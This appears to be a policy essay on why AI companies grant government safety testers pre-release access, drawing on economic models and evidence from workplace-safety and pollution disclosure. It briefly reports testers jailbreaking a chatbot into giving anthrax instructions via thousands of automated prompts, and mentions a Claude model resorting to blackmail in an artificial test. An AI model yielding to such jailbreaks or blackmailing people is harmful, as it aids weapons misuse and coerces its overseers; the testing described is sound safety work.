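# Public pressure and reputation as a way to get AI companies to cooperate with government safety testing

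## Government safety testing and the promises companies have made about it

In government safety testing, public employees examine a company's AI model for dangerous abilities and for weak safeguards against misuse. These abilities might include helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a corporate network without human help. The testers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make. Britain and the United States announced the first government testing bodies in November 2023. Within a year, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it.

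A government that wants to test a frontier model before its public release usually needs the developer's cooperation, because only the developer holds the model and the testers usually cannot compel access. Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the British, American and Japanese testing bodies. The American body has no subpoena power and cannot delay a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* (May 2026). Paul Sandle reported in August 2026 that the British body receives models before release from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company can also withhold a model, and Anthropic did so with one it launched that September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

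Some governments do impose legal requirements on AI companies. China requires providers of many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. However, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's rules mainly target harmful content and security flaws, not catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the makers of the most powerful models. California and New York have passed laws that make large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. British and American testers have no comparable legal power to obtain an unreleased model.

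### What a testing body does

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the government's science and technology department. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has had less money, with about $10 million for 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*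 describes its task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But in November 2026 its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the British body's first year, gives the fullest account of how a test runs. Much of the work happens before anyone outside the company has access to the model. Institute staff choose a model to test, usually one they expect to match or beat the best existing ones, judging roughly by the computing power used to train it. They write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, because the company may allow only a short time for testing before launch. They also give each company and each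 exercise a code name and restrict the work to a named list of people.

Once the company has opened access, testing goes in tiers. Automated questions and tasks come first, and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results show a worrying jump over earlier models, specialists spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand and inventing new attacks on its safeguards. For the most serious cases, the plan is several weeks of full red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers, and possibly trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. UK AISI described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, so testers may not always have had time to complete them.

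The testers then report to the company before release, but they have no veto in this process, and the company decides what to change. The Star describes one session in which four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, then complied after custom software sent it thousands of prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix such problems and report back.

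The timing of a test matters because a release is hard to undo. If testers find a dangerous ability before launch, the company can strengthen a safeguard, limit who gets the model or hold it back before any outsider has used that ability. When testing starts only at launch, attackers can start work on the same day as the testers. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone may keep a copy that later repairs won't reach. Testing after release is still useful because companies update their models and add tools to them, and UK AISI tests both before and after release. But testers then need little from the company beyond an account that any customer could open. Only the company can give access before release, so most of the argument about cooperation concerns that access.

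### Six rungs of cooperation

A company can truthfully announce that it "works with" a testing body while giving that body very little, so it helps to distinguish what the company might provide, from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What the company provides | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public documents | A safety framework (its policy on which risks it measures and how it will respond) and a model card describing each model and its tests | The company's own account |
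| 2. Ordinary access after release | The product that customers use | A check on that account, once the public is already exposed |
| 3. Access before release | The model, or a near-final version, for days or weeks | Findings that arrive while the company can still change its plans |
| 4. Access with safeguards removed | A version that does not refuse, filters that testers can switch off, permission to train the model further | A measure of what the model can do if its safeguards fail |
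| 5. Internal safety information | In-house test results, the design of safeguards, details of training | A way to tell whether the outside tests missed something |
| 6. Acting on the findings | Repairs, restrictions, delay | A change in the risk itself |

The step from the third rung to the fourth matters because a tester who has only the finished product learns just how well it refuses dangerous requests. A model that refuses may still hold dangerous knowledge, which anyone who breaks or removes the safeguards will get. The AI Security Institute therefore called it essential to have a version of the model without trained refusals and to be able to turn safeguards on and off. The Next Web reports that developers frequently give American testers versions with reduced guardrails.

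Evidence about the fifth rung conflicts. UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star, but the institute advertises privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both can be true if companies share some internal matters and guard others. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, gave the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for work on specific weaknesses. What governments should see at this level is also unsettled. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this question for the period before training starts, when there is no model to test and a company could share only information.

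A company can skip rungs. For example, it can reach the sixth without the third by repairing a flaw that testers found after release. The rungs also don't measure how much access testers had, so three days with an unreleased model and six weeks with it both count as the third.

### What the companies promised

Outsiders usually judge the companies against two sets of written promises. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

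The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. In the first, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, drawing on "independent domain experts". In the second, they agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In the sixth, they promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, including the safety tests they had run.

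The commitments fall short of a promise to let the government test models. The outside experts could be contractors chosen by the company. The companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information, and they would do so through a forum for standards and good practice, not by delivering models to a laboratory. The commitments also cover only generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and it is unclear whether that threshold was meant to stay at its 2023 level or move with the technology.

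The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and explicitly mentioned governments. The British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the list and the text. Seven of the signatories had also made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

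Three of the eight Seoul commitments relate to government testing. In commitment I, on assessing risk, the companies agreed that they "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The evaluators could include "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments" and other bodies that those governments think suitable. Under commitment VII, companies should share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, again "as appropriate". In commitment VIII, they agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

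"As appropriate" leaves the judgement to the company, and a company can honour commitment VIII by stating that no government took part. The Seoul text does commit companies to answering in public, and critics can use those answers. "Home governments" means the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. None of the sixteen first signatories had its headquarters in Britain, so Britain, which had the largest testing body, had no claim on any of them as a home government.

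Neither document carries a penalty, and neither does the newest promise. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

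### The argument for informal pressure, and its rivals

One reason a company might agree to testing, even if nobody can punish it for refusing, is that refusal can damage its reputation. So few companies build frontier models that a refusal stands out, and when most of them admit the testers, journalists, legislators and the company's own staff can ask the holdout what it has to hide. If it answers badly, it may lose customers, recruits, investors and goodwill in government. Agreeing requires fairly little, since the company gives some weeks of access and some engineers' time to testers who work under government secrecy rules and cannot stop the launch. Officials then need only ask for access and make the request public. They can do this years before a legislature passes a law, and they can do it to foreign companies. The pressure may grow over time, because a company that has agreed before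 will attract news coverage if it later refuses.

That is the strongest form of the argument. It works even if companies are not virtuous and no law is expected, but only if outsiders can see what a company has done. Anyone can check whether a model card exists, and a testing body can announce that it had a model before launch. Hardly anyone can check whether the testers had the safeguards switched off, or whether the company ignored the findings. Reputation should therefore have the most influence on the first three rungs of the ladder. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that failing a safety test may itself harm a company's reputation, so concern for reputation can also give a company with a doubtful model a reason to avoid strict testers.

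Reputation also has three rivals as an explanation for the cooperation that has taken place.

The most serious alternative explanation is the threat of regulation. Companies may cooperate because refusing would bring binding rules or other official action. Araujo and colleagues think that belonging to government has probably helped the testing bodies negotiate access, because companies fear stronger enforcement if they do not comply voluntarily. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, also sees an effort to avoid strict British and American rules. The threat was visible from the start, since the White House text of 2023 describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The Next Web calls the American testers' leverage "reputational and political", which combines the two explanations.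 They are hard to separate in practice, because a headline that embarrasses a company also strengthens the case for a bill. But if a government makes clear that it does not want to regulate, reputational pressure could continue without the regulatory threat.

Companies may also cooperate because they benefit commercially. Government testers offer skilled work at no charge, and they have access to national security information that the companies lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes. A company that learns from them how to stop an attack has a better product to sell. If this were the main motive, companies would cooperate even in complete secrecy, and would favour whichever testers were most useful to them.

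The last alternative explanation is that the people who run the companies may believe outside testing is right. Several have said so. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI describing work of this kind as "integral to our mission", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling government capacity to measure AI models critical. Such statements are weak evidence, since a company that cared only about its image would have made the same ones. Better evidence would be cooperation that disadvantaged the company and that no outsider could see.

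The four motives can operate together, and it will rarely be clear from a single decision to admit testers which of them was decisive. Judging whether pressure worked requires knowing what the company would have done without it. If the company would have admitted testers anyway, because it wanted free expertise or believed in testing, its cooperation is not evidence that pressure works, even if officials had pushed hard for it.

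## Why a company might grant access it could refuse

A company asked to allow pre-deployment testing can weigh the consequences of refusing against the burden of the test. Reputation, the threat of regulation, commercial benefit and conviction all affect this comparison, and a simple formula shows how large their combined effect must be before the company agrees.

### A simple model of the decision

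The company grants access when

*p* × *R* + Δ*q* × *L* + *B* > *C*

- *p* is the chance that people who matter to the company notice a refusal.
- *R* is the reputational cost if they do.
- Δ*q* is the rise in the chance of regulation that the refusal causes.
- *L* is what that regulation would cost the company.
- *B* is the direct benefit of the test, such as free expert advice.
- *C* is the cost of access.

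The direct benefit alone can be large enough to persuade a company to grant access. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions a parallel from pollution, that waste may be a sign of inefficient production, and if so, a firm saves money by cleaning up. Company leaders who believe in outside testing will act as though *B* were larger than it appears in the accounts.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers risk when they report safety information. Trade secrets may reach competitors, bad results may hurt the company's reputation, and disclosures may expose it to lawsuits. Rivals that don't report avoid these risks. Testing before release can also delay the launch.

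Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders would notice a refusal half the time, and that a noticed refusal would cost the company $60 million in lost contracts and recruits. The expected cost of refusing is then $30 million. Refusing would also raise the chance of a law that would cost the company $1 billion by one percentage point, which adds $10 million. The testers' advice is worth another $5 million, so agreeing is worth $45 million. But the test would delay the launch by four days at $5 million a day, with a 1% chance of a leak costing $500 million and a 10% chance of an embarrassing finding costing $120 million. The expected cost of access is $37 million, so the company agrees.

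| Change to the example | Value of agreeing | Cost of access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45m | $37m | Agree |
| Outsiders would notice a refusal 30% of the time | $33m | $37m | Refuse |
| Refusing has no effect on the chance of a law | $35m | $37m | Refuse |
| The testers' advice is worthless | $40m | $37m | Agree |
| The test delays the launch by six days | $45m | $47m | Refuse |

In this example, the company would refuse access if either the reputational harm or the regulatory threat disappeared. Both were necessary, so neither can be singled out as the real cause. The advice made no difference to the decision.

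Suppose the testers ask the same company for a version with its safeguards removed. Few outsiders would hear of a refusal, so *p* might fall to 10%, while the chance of the testers finding something alarming might double to 20%. Agreeing would then be worth $21 million and cost $49 million. But the testing body knows about every refusal and can tell ministers, so a regulatory threat can influence decisions the public never hears about, if officials are willing to act on what they know.

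### Threats of law, and companies that leave the work to others

Economists developed the theory of regulatory threats to explain why firms cut pollution when no law required it. In the basic version, a regulator bargains with one polluter. If the talks fail, the legislature passes a law with probability *q*, and complying with it costs the firm *L*. The firm will therefore accept a voluntary measure only if it costs less than *q* × *L*. If the law would cost the firm $1 billion, the firm will spend up to $500 million to avoid it when the chance of passage is 50%, but no more than $20 million when the chance is 2%.

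Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, showed that a bargain that suits both sides always exists when there is a single firm. The bargain generally cuts pollution more when the threatened law is more likely to pass. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, though it may not. They published a related article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in 1998. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that several other scholars also expect voluntary approaches to work best alongside a strong threat.

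In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) studied firms that act before any regulator approaches them. Consumers can campaign for a law, but organising takes time and money, so firms need only regulate themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and getting it passed would cost $70 million. If firms volunteer measures worth slightly more than $30 million to the public, the law would add less than $70 million, and the public would have no reason to campaign for it. Firms can offer less when the public finds it harder to organise.

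Both models imply that if an AI company thinks legislation is unlikely, it will offer only a small concession, such as a few days of testing on a nearly finished product. The loosely worded White House commitments of 2023 fit this pattern, although companies might have preferred vague wording for other reasons.

Maxwell and colleagues also report that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by the membership of conservation groups, rose. But a larger membership also means more people will think badly of a polluter, so this evidence cannot fully separate the effect of regulatory threat from that of reputation.

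Companies can also change the chance that a law passes. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats that chance as the outcome of a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. An AI company could likewise spend money to defeat a bill, and would then need to promise the government less. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has blocked anything stronger. If that is why a government relies on voluntary testing, companies that know this have little reason to fear a law.

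A threat against a whole industry also tempts each firm to leave the work of averting it to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms if they don't do this voluntarily. If both cooperate, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one cooperates, it has to cut 4 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither cooperates, the tax leaves each with $64. Each firm would rather the other made the cuts, but one of them will give in, because $84 is better than $64. Dawson and Segerson find that with more firms, some volunteer, the rest free-ride, and the industry still meets its target.

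The volunteer cooperates because the tax is certain to follow if it stops. An AI company can seldom be so sure its choice matters, since the chance of a law also depends on elections, lobbying and how other companies behave. If refusing raised that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point in the worked example, avoiding the increase would be worth $1 million instead of $10 million. The company would then refuse, because agreeing would be worth $36 million and cost $37 million.

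Free-riding should be harder in frontier AI than in pollution. A firm can cut its emissions further to make up for another's, but extra tests on OpenAI's models reveal nothing about the dangers of xAI's. There are also so few developers that one large company's refusal might prompt legislators to pass a bill. Refusing mainly damages the reputation of the company that refuses. If its rivals cooperate, that company may feel safer from legislation, but its refusal looks worse.

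### When silence counts as bad news

Companies have little reason to announce a refusal, so outsiders usually see a launch with no mention of government testing. How much pressure the company then faces depends on what outsiders conclude from the omission.

According to a well-known result in economics, they should conclude the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but may not lie. If the box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer always assumes the lowest number that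 fits the label, so the seller does best to state the true number.

The same reasoning works for several companies at once. Suppose government testers have given five AI companies safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each company scored the average, 60. The companies with 100 and 80 look better if they publish, so they do. The average of the remaining companies is now 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. The average falls to 30, the company with 40 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last company did worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

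Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that the same conclusion holds if communication costs nothing and buyers can tell when a seller is withholding information.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers might stay silent even when disclosure would not harm their business. As Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter summarise the argument in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, a manager may have no information, so one with bad news can pass for one with no news. Managers therefore disclose results above a certain threshold and withhold the rest.

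Suppose the testers have examined only half of all AI companies, and outsiders don't know which half. The scores are spread evenly over the same five values, so an untested company would score 60 on average. Companies that scored 60 or more still publish their results. Those that scored 20 or 40 stay silent and look better for it, because outsiders can't tell them from the untested companies and assume a score of about 51 for every silent company. If the testers had missed only a tenth of companies, those with 40 would publish too, and only those with 20 would withhold their results.

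Unpublished government tests closely resemble Dye's case. The testing body chooses which models to request and may say nothing publicly about any of them. If a company launches a model without mentioning a test, the body may never have asked, the company may have refused, or the test may have gone badly. The body could remove much of this doubt and make refusals visible by publishing which models it had requested and which it had received, without any findings. If it also announced when it had delivered a report, a company that published nothing about the results would invite suspicion. The Seoul commitment to explain governments' role serves a similar purpose.

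Later events can reveal that a company has been withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that managers sometimes respond to bad news from elsewhere by disclosing that things are less bad than people feared, which shows that they already had the information. An AI company would do the same if it answered reports of a broken safeguard by saying that government testers had already judged the flaw to be minor. Competition also makes it harder to stay silent. Stivers, in *Unraveling of Information*, finds that a firm will publish an unflattering result if the comparison makes its rivals look worse, even when buyers are unsure whether the information exists.

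Real audiences may be less suspicious than these theories require. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and otherwise withheld it. Their audiences tended to assume the withheld information was better than it was.

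Audiences may also disagree about what counts as a good result. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng argue in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that a risk-averse firm unsure what its audience wants will disclose middling results and withhold extreme ones. This is a particular problem with tests for dangerous abilities, because a finding that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks would alarm a legislator but might impress a military customer. If Bond and Zeng are right, companies are least likely to publish the extreme results, which matter most.

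### Pressure from campaigners and officials

Some pressure on companies does not involve government. The political economist David Baron used the term "private politics" for campaigns in which activists make a demand of a firm and threaten a boycott or bad publicity if it refuses. Innes and Sam (2008), who cite Baron's work, include deterring boycotts among the reasons firms cut pollution voluntarily. A company may give in because it expects to lose less by settling than by fighting, even if no legislator has taken an interest.

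A company can also profit from a good reputation when there is no public campaign. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, models a firm whose customers cannot easily judge the environmental quality of its goods. The firm may let quality slip if it sells only once, but if it sells repeatedly, it may find it worthwhile to build a reputation for quality even with no law in prospect, given certain assumptions about what consumers know.

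*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how officials can use pressure. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Officials start at the bottom with persuasion, where they hope to settle most cases. If a firm resists, they move up to warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally the loss of its licence. If it starts to cooperate, they move back down. Persuasion works partly because the firm knows that harsher measures will follow if it resists.

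If a company refuses access, a testing body without legal powers can only ask again, complain in private or criticise the company in public. The next step is legislation, which may take years and would also burden the companies that cooperated. A government seems very unlikely to go that far over a single refusal. The testing body also has a reason to avoid public criticism, because it will want access to the company's next model.

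Smaller rewards and penalties could fill the gap. Innes and Sam describe Performance Track, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency offered participating firms less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. When buying software, a government could similarly favour AI suppliers that give its testers access. That might well secure more access, but companies would then be cooperating partly for official rewards as well as for their reputation.

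### Objections to the argument

Delay may hurt a company in a race more than the argument for informal pressure assumes. If a rival is about to launch, a few days' wait could do more damage than a month of bad press. In the worked example, two extra days were enough to change the decision. Supporters can reply that testing need not delay a launch, because the testers can work while the company finishes its own checks. Delay also matters less if every competitor faces the same test. For safety reporting, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit in advance as a group and pay a deposit, which they get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

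That reply is convincing for a test that lasts a few days, but much less so for the several weeks of red-teaming that UK AISI plans for the most serious cases. Few companies could fit that into a hurried launch. A company under competitive pressure may well admit the testers and then give them too little time.

An open company can also attract more criticism than a secretive one, because it gets bad press when it looks for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds, while a rival that never looked has nothing to report. Anthropic, for example, attracted hostile coverage in 2025 after it disclosed that a Claude model had resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone worry that sharing results with government could discourage companies from running revealing tests. They suggest assuring companies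 about how officials will use the information, and perhaps protecting them from liability.

Kolt and colleagues propose sending commercially sensitive details only to governments, and removing companies' names from some of the reports that go to other developers and outside experts. This confidentiality makes cooperation less risky for companies, but it also weakens the public pressure to cooperate if the public cannot tell who did. A testing body can avoid this problem by naming the companies that took part and keeping its findings confidential. The public would then know which companies had refused, though not whether the tested models were safe.

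A company might also promise far more than it does. It gets credit for a promise immediately, while outsiders may need years to find out whether it kept its word. A company concerned only with appearances would sign every pledge and then provide the least access the wording allowed. Still, a public promise makes a later refusal more damaging, because critics can accuse the company of breaking its word as well as refusing a request. But they can do so only if the promise is specific enough to break, unlike the "as appropriate" clauses agreed at Seoul. Officials who want access would therefore do better to press for dates, durations and types of access than for more signatures.

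### Telling reputation apart from regulatory threat

A single scandal can strengthen both pressures, so the best evidence comes from cases where only one of them changes, or where the two affect different companies.

| Situation | If reputation is the main cause | If regulatory threat is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A bill fails, or the government rules out regulation, while press attention continues | Cooperation continues | Cooperation declines |
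| Officials would know about a refusal but the public would not | Companies refuse more often | Companies agree about as often as they do in public |
| The request comes from a government that could not regulate the company | Companies agree if the public respects the testers | Companies refuse, or give less than they give to governments that could |
| Some companies depend more than others on public trust | The companies that depend on it most cooperate most | The companies that the expected law would hurt most cooperate most |
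| A testing body starts naming companies that refuse, with no bill in prospect | Refusals become rarer | Little changes |
| A binding law takes effect, and nobody expects a stricter one | Companies still do more than it requires | Companies do only what it requires |

Secret refusals are hard to study because outsiders rarely learn about them unless an official talks or a document leaks. The failure of a bill is public, but if companies kept cooperating afterwards, that would not prove that reputation was the cause. They might expect the next government to revive the bill, find the testers useful, or believe in testing. It would be stronger evidence if refusals fell after a testing body began naming the companies that refused. Publishing names does not make the testers more useful or give companies a new reason to believe in testing, so if no law was expected, concern for reputation would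 be the most likely explanation.

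## What publicity and voluntary programmes have achieved in other fields

Regulators in other fields have been publicly naming companies for decades, and economists have measured what the companies did afterwards. The most careful study concerns workplace safety in the United States. Research on pollution is more extensive and covers both compulsory disclosure and voluntary pledges. The cases from clinical trials and facial-analysis software are closer to AI testing.

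### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces each year. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that high. The releases listed what the inspectors had found and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

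*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the threshold to measure the effect of this publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first was far more likely to appear in the local paper. Any sudden difference in later outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the publicity. The design would fail if employers or inspectors could adjust fines to fall on one side of the threshold, but OSHA never announced it, and Johnson's 2017 draft found no unusual cluster of fines on either side.

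Johnson mainly studied the fined workplace's neighbours, the facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Their managers probably read the same newspapers and trade press. Johnson's appendix covers 9,761 inspections of these neighbours in the three years after each fine. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit when the original fine was just over the threshold than when it was just under. OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives an effect for the release itself of about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Within 50 kilometres, the fall was smaller, at 0.66 violations.

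An ordinary inspection also improves safety, but mainly at the workplace that inspectors visit. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), other research found 48% fewer violations when inspectors returned to the same facility. A press release reaches many workplaces at once, and Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one release. The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, but it counted only facilities within 5 kilometres, so the estimate depends partly on the size of the area included. The draft also found fewer serious accidents, with inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations falling by 47% among the neighbours of workplaces just over the threshold.

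Managers might have improved safety because they feared for their reputation or because the news reminded them that OSHA hands out large fines. Johnson tested one version of the second explanation, that managers read the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. If so, they would mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that the releases described. In the published appendix, those violations fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all other violations fell by the same amount. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the violations described in the releases were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25%, compared with about 15% for the others.

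The evidence on unions is more persuasive. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at similar facilities within 10 kilometres in areas with many unionised workplaces, but had essentially no effect in areas with few. News of a dangerous workplace apparently changed employers' behaviour only where workers had the bargaining power to use it. The effect was also larger where the main newspaper was a small local one, which was more likely to run the story.

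A testing body that announced a company's refusal would also need an audience able to punish the company for it. But declining a voluntary test is legal, unlike the violations in OSHA's press releases. Much of the effect of those releases also came from employers who had probably never thought about bad publicity until a neighbour received it. The few companies that build frontier models already know that journalists are watching them, so they would learn little from seeing another company named.

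For AI, it would be more useful to know how the named workplace itself responded, but the evidence on that is weak. In 468 repeat inspections, workplaces fined just over the threshold had 1.4 fewer violations than those fined just under it. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance.

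### Publishing pollution figures

Since 1987, US manufacturers above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in its Toxics Release Inventory. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that when the figures were first published, in June 1989, journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher figures. Firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of publication. In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the firms whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

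Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, warns against concluding from earlier work that investors punished polluters for their bad reputation and that the polluters reformed in response. Shares may fall because investors expect fines, clean-up bills or the loss of government contracts. Several studies of spills and prosecutions found that these costs explained the whole fall in price, so none of it could be attributed to reputation. The firms with the worst figures may also have improved because they had the cheapest cuts still to make, or because the earlier figures came from an unusually bad year.

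A falling share price does not always lead to reform. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) examines an unexpected change in US rules that made it easier for shareholders to force votes on climate proposals. Shares in high-emitting firms fell by 1.6%, but the paper finds no sign that the firms cut emissions, pledged to cut them or invested more in clean technology. The firms did spend more time talking to campaigners and other stakeholders. An AI company under pressure could similarly meet officials more often without giving testers more access.

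Disclosure can also work without public anger. Tomar (2023) found that industrial facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after a US programme made them measure and report the gases. Managers appear to have used the figures to compare their plants with others. Cohen reports that environmental managers watch competitors' disclosures to see where their own company ranks. If testing bodies published how many days they had each model before release, and which safeguards were removed for testing, a company might offer more access simply because it saw that it was behind.

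However, these programmes required firms to report, so they show what companies do once the facts are public, whereas government testers must first persuade an AI company to let them find out the facts. The inventory also produced comparable figures for thousands of plants every year, so a firm could prove it had improved. Even then, Cohen describes how a firm might look cleaner on paper by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier, or by concentrating on a notorious chemical that it releases in tiny amounts while neglecting one that does more harm. Similarly, if outsiders counted only the models tested, an AI company could score well by offering its least worrying ones.

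### Pledges without penalties

The EPA's 33/50 programme closely resembled the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024. In 1991 the agency began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut national releases of 17 chemicals from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to set a numerical target, and they could drop out without penalty. In return, the agency named them in its reports and sent them certificates. Releases had halved by 1994, a year early, although cuts that companies had made before the programme began counted towards the goal.

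Khanna and Damon (1999) credited the programme with lowering emissions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, challenged that conclusion using a sample of invited firms from 19 industry groups. They found that the programme had attracted some of the worst polluters, but that emissions fell between 1991 and 1995 because of an independent trend, so the companies would probably have made the cuts anyway.

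Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared individual plants. All 2,034 belonged to companies that had joined 33/50, but only some of the plants had made a commitment of their own. Those plants cut their emissions no more than the rest. The comparison did not test the effect of publicity, because the EPA praised the parent company whichever plant cut its emissions, and Vidovic and Khanna chose the sample for that reason. They also mention a 2009 study by Bi and Khanna, which included plants of non-participating companies and found that joining did reduce emissions. The studies therefore do not settle whether 33/50 reduced emissions beyond the existing trend.

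Companies joined the programme partly for green marketing and partly because of potential legal liability, according to research that Innes and Sam cite. The prospect of a better reputation can thus be enough to make a company sign a pledge but not to change what it does. An AI company that already hires outside testers could likewise promise external testing at no extra cost.

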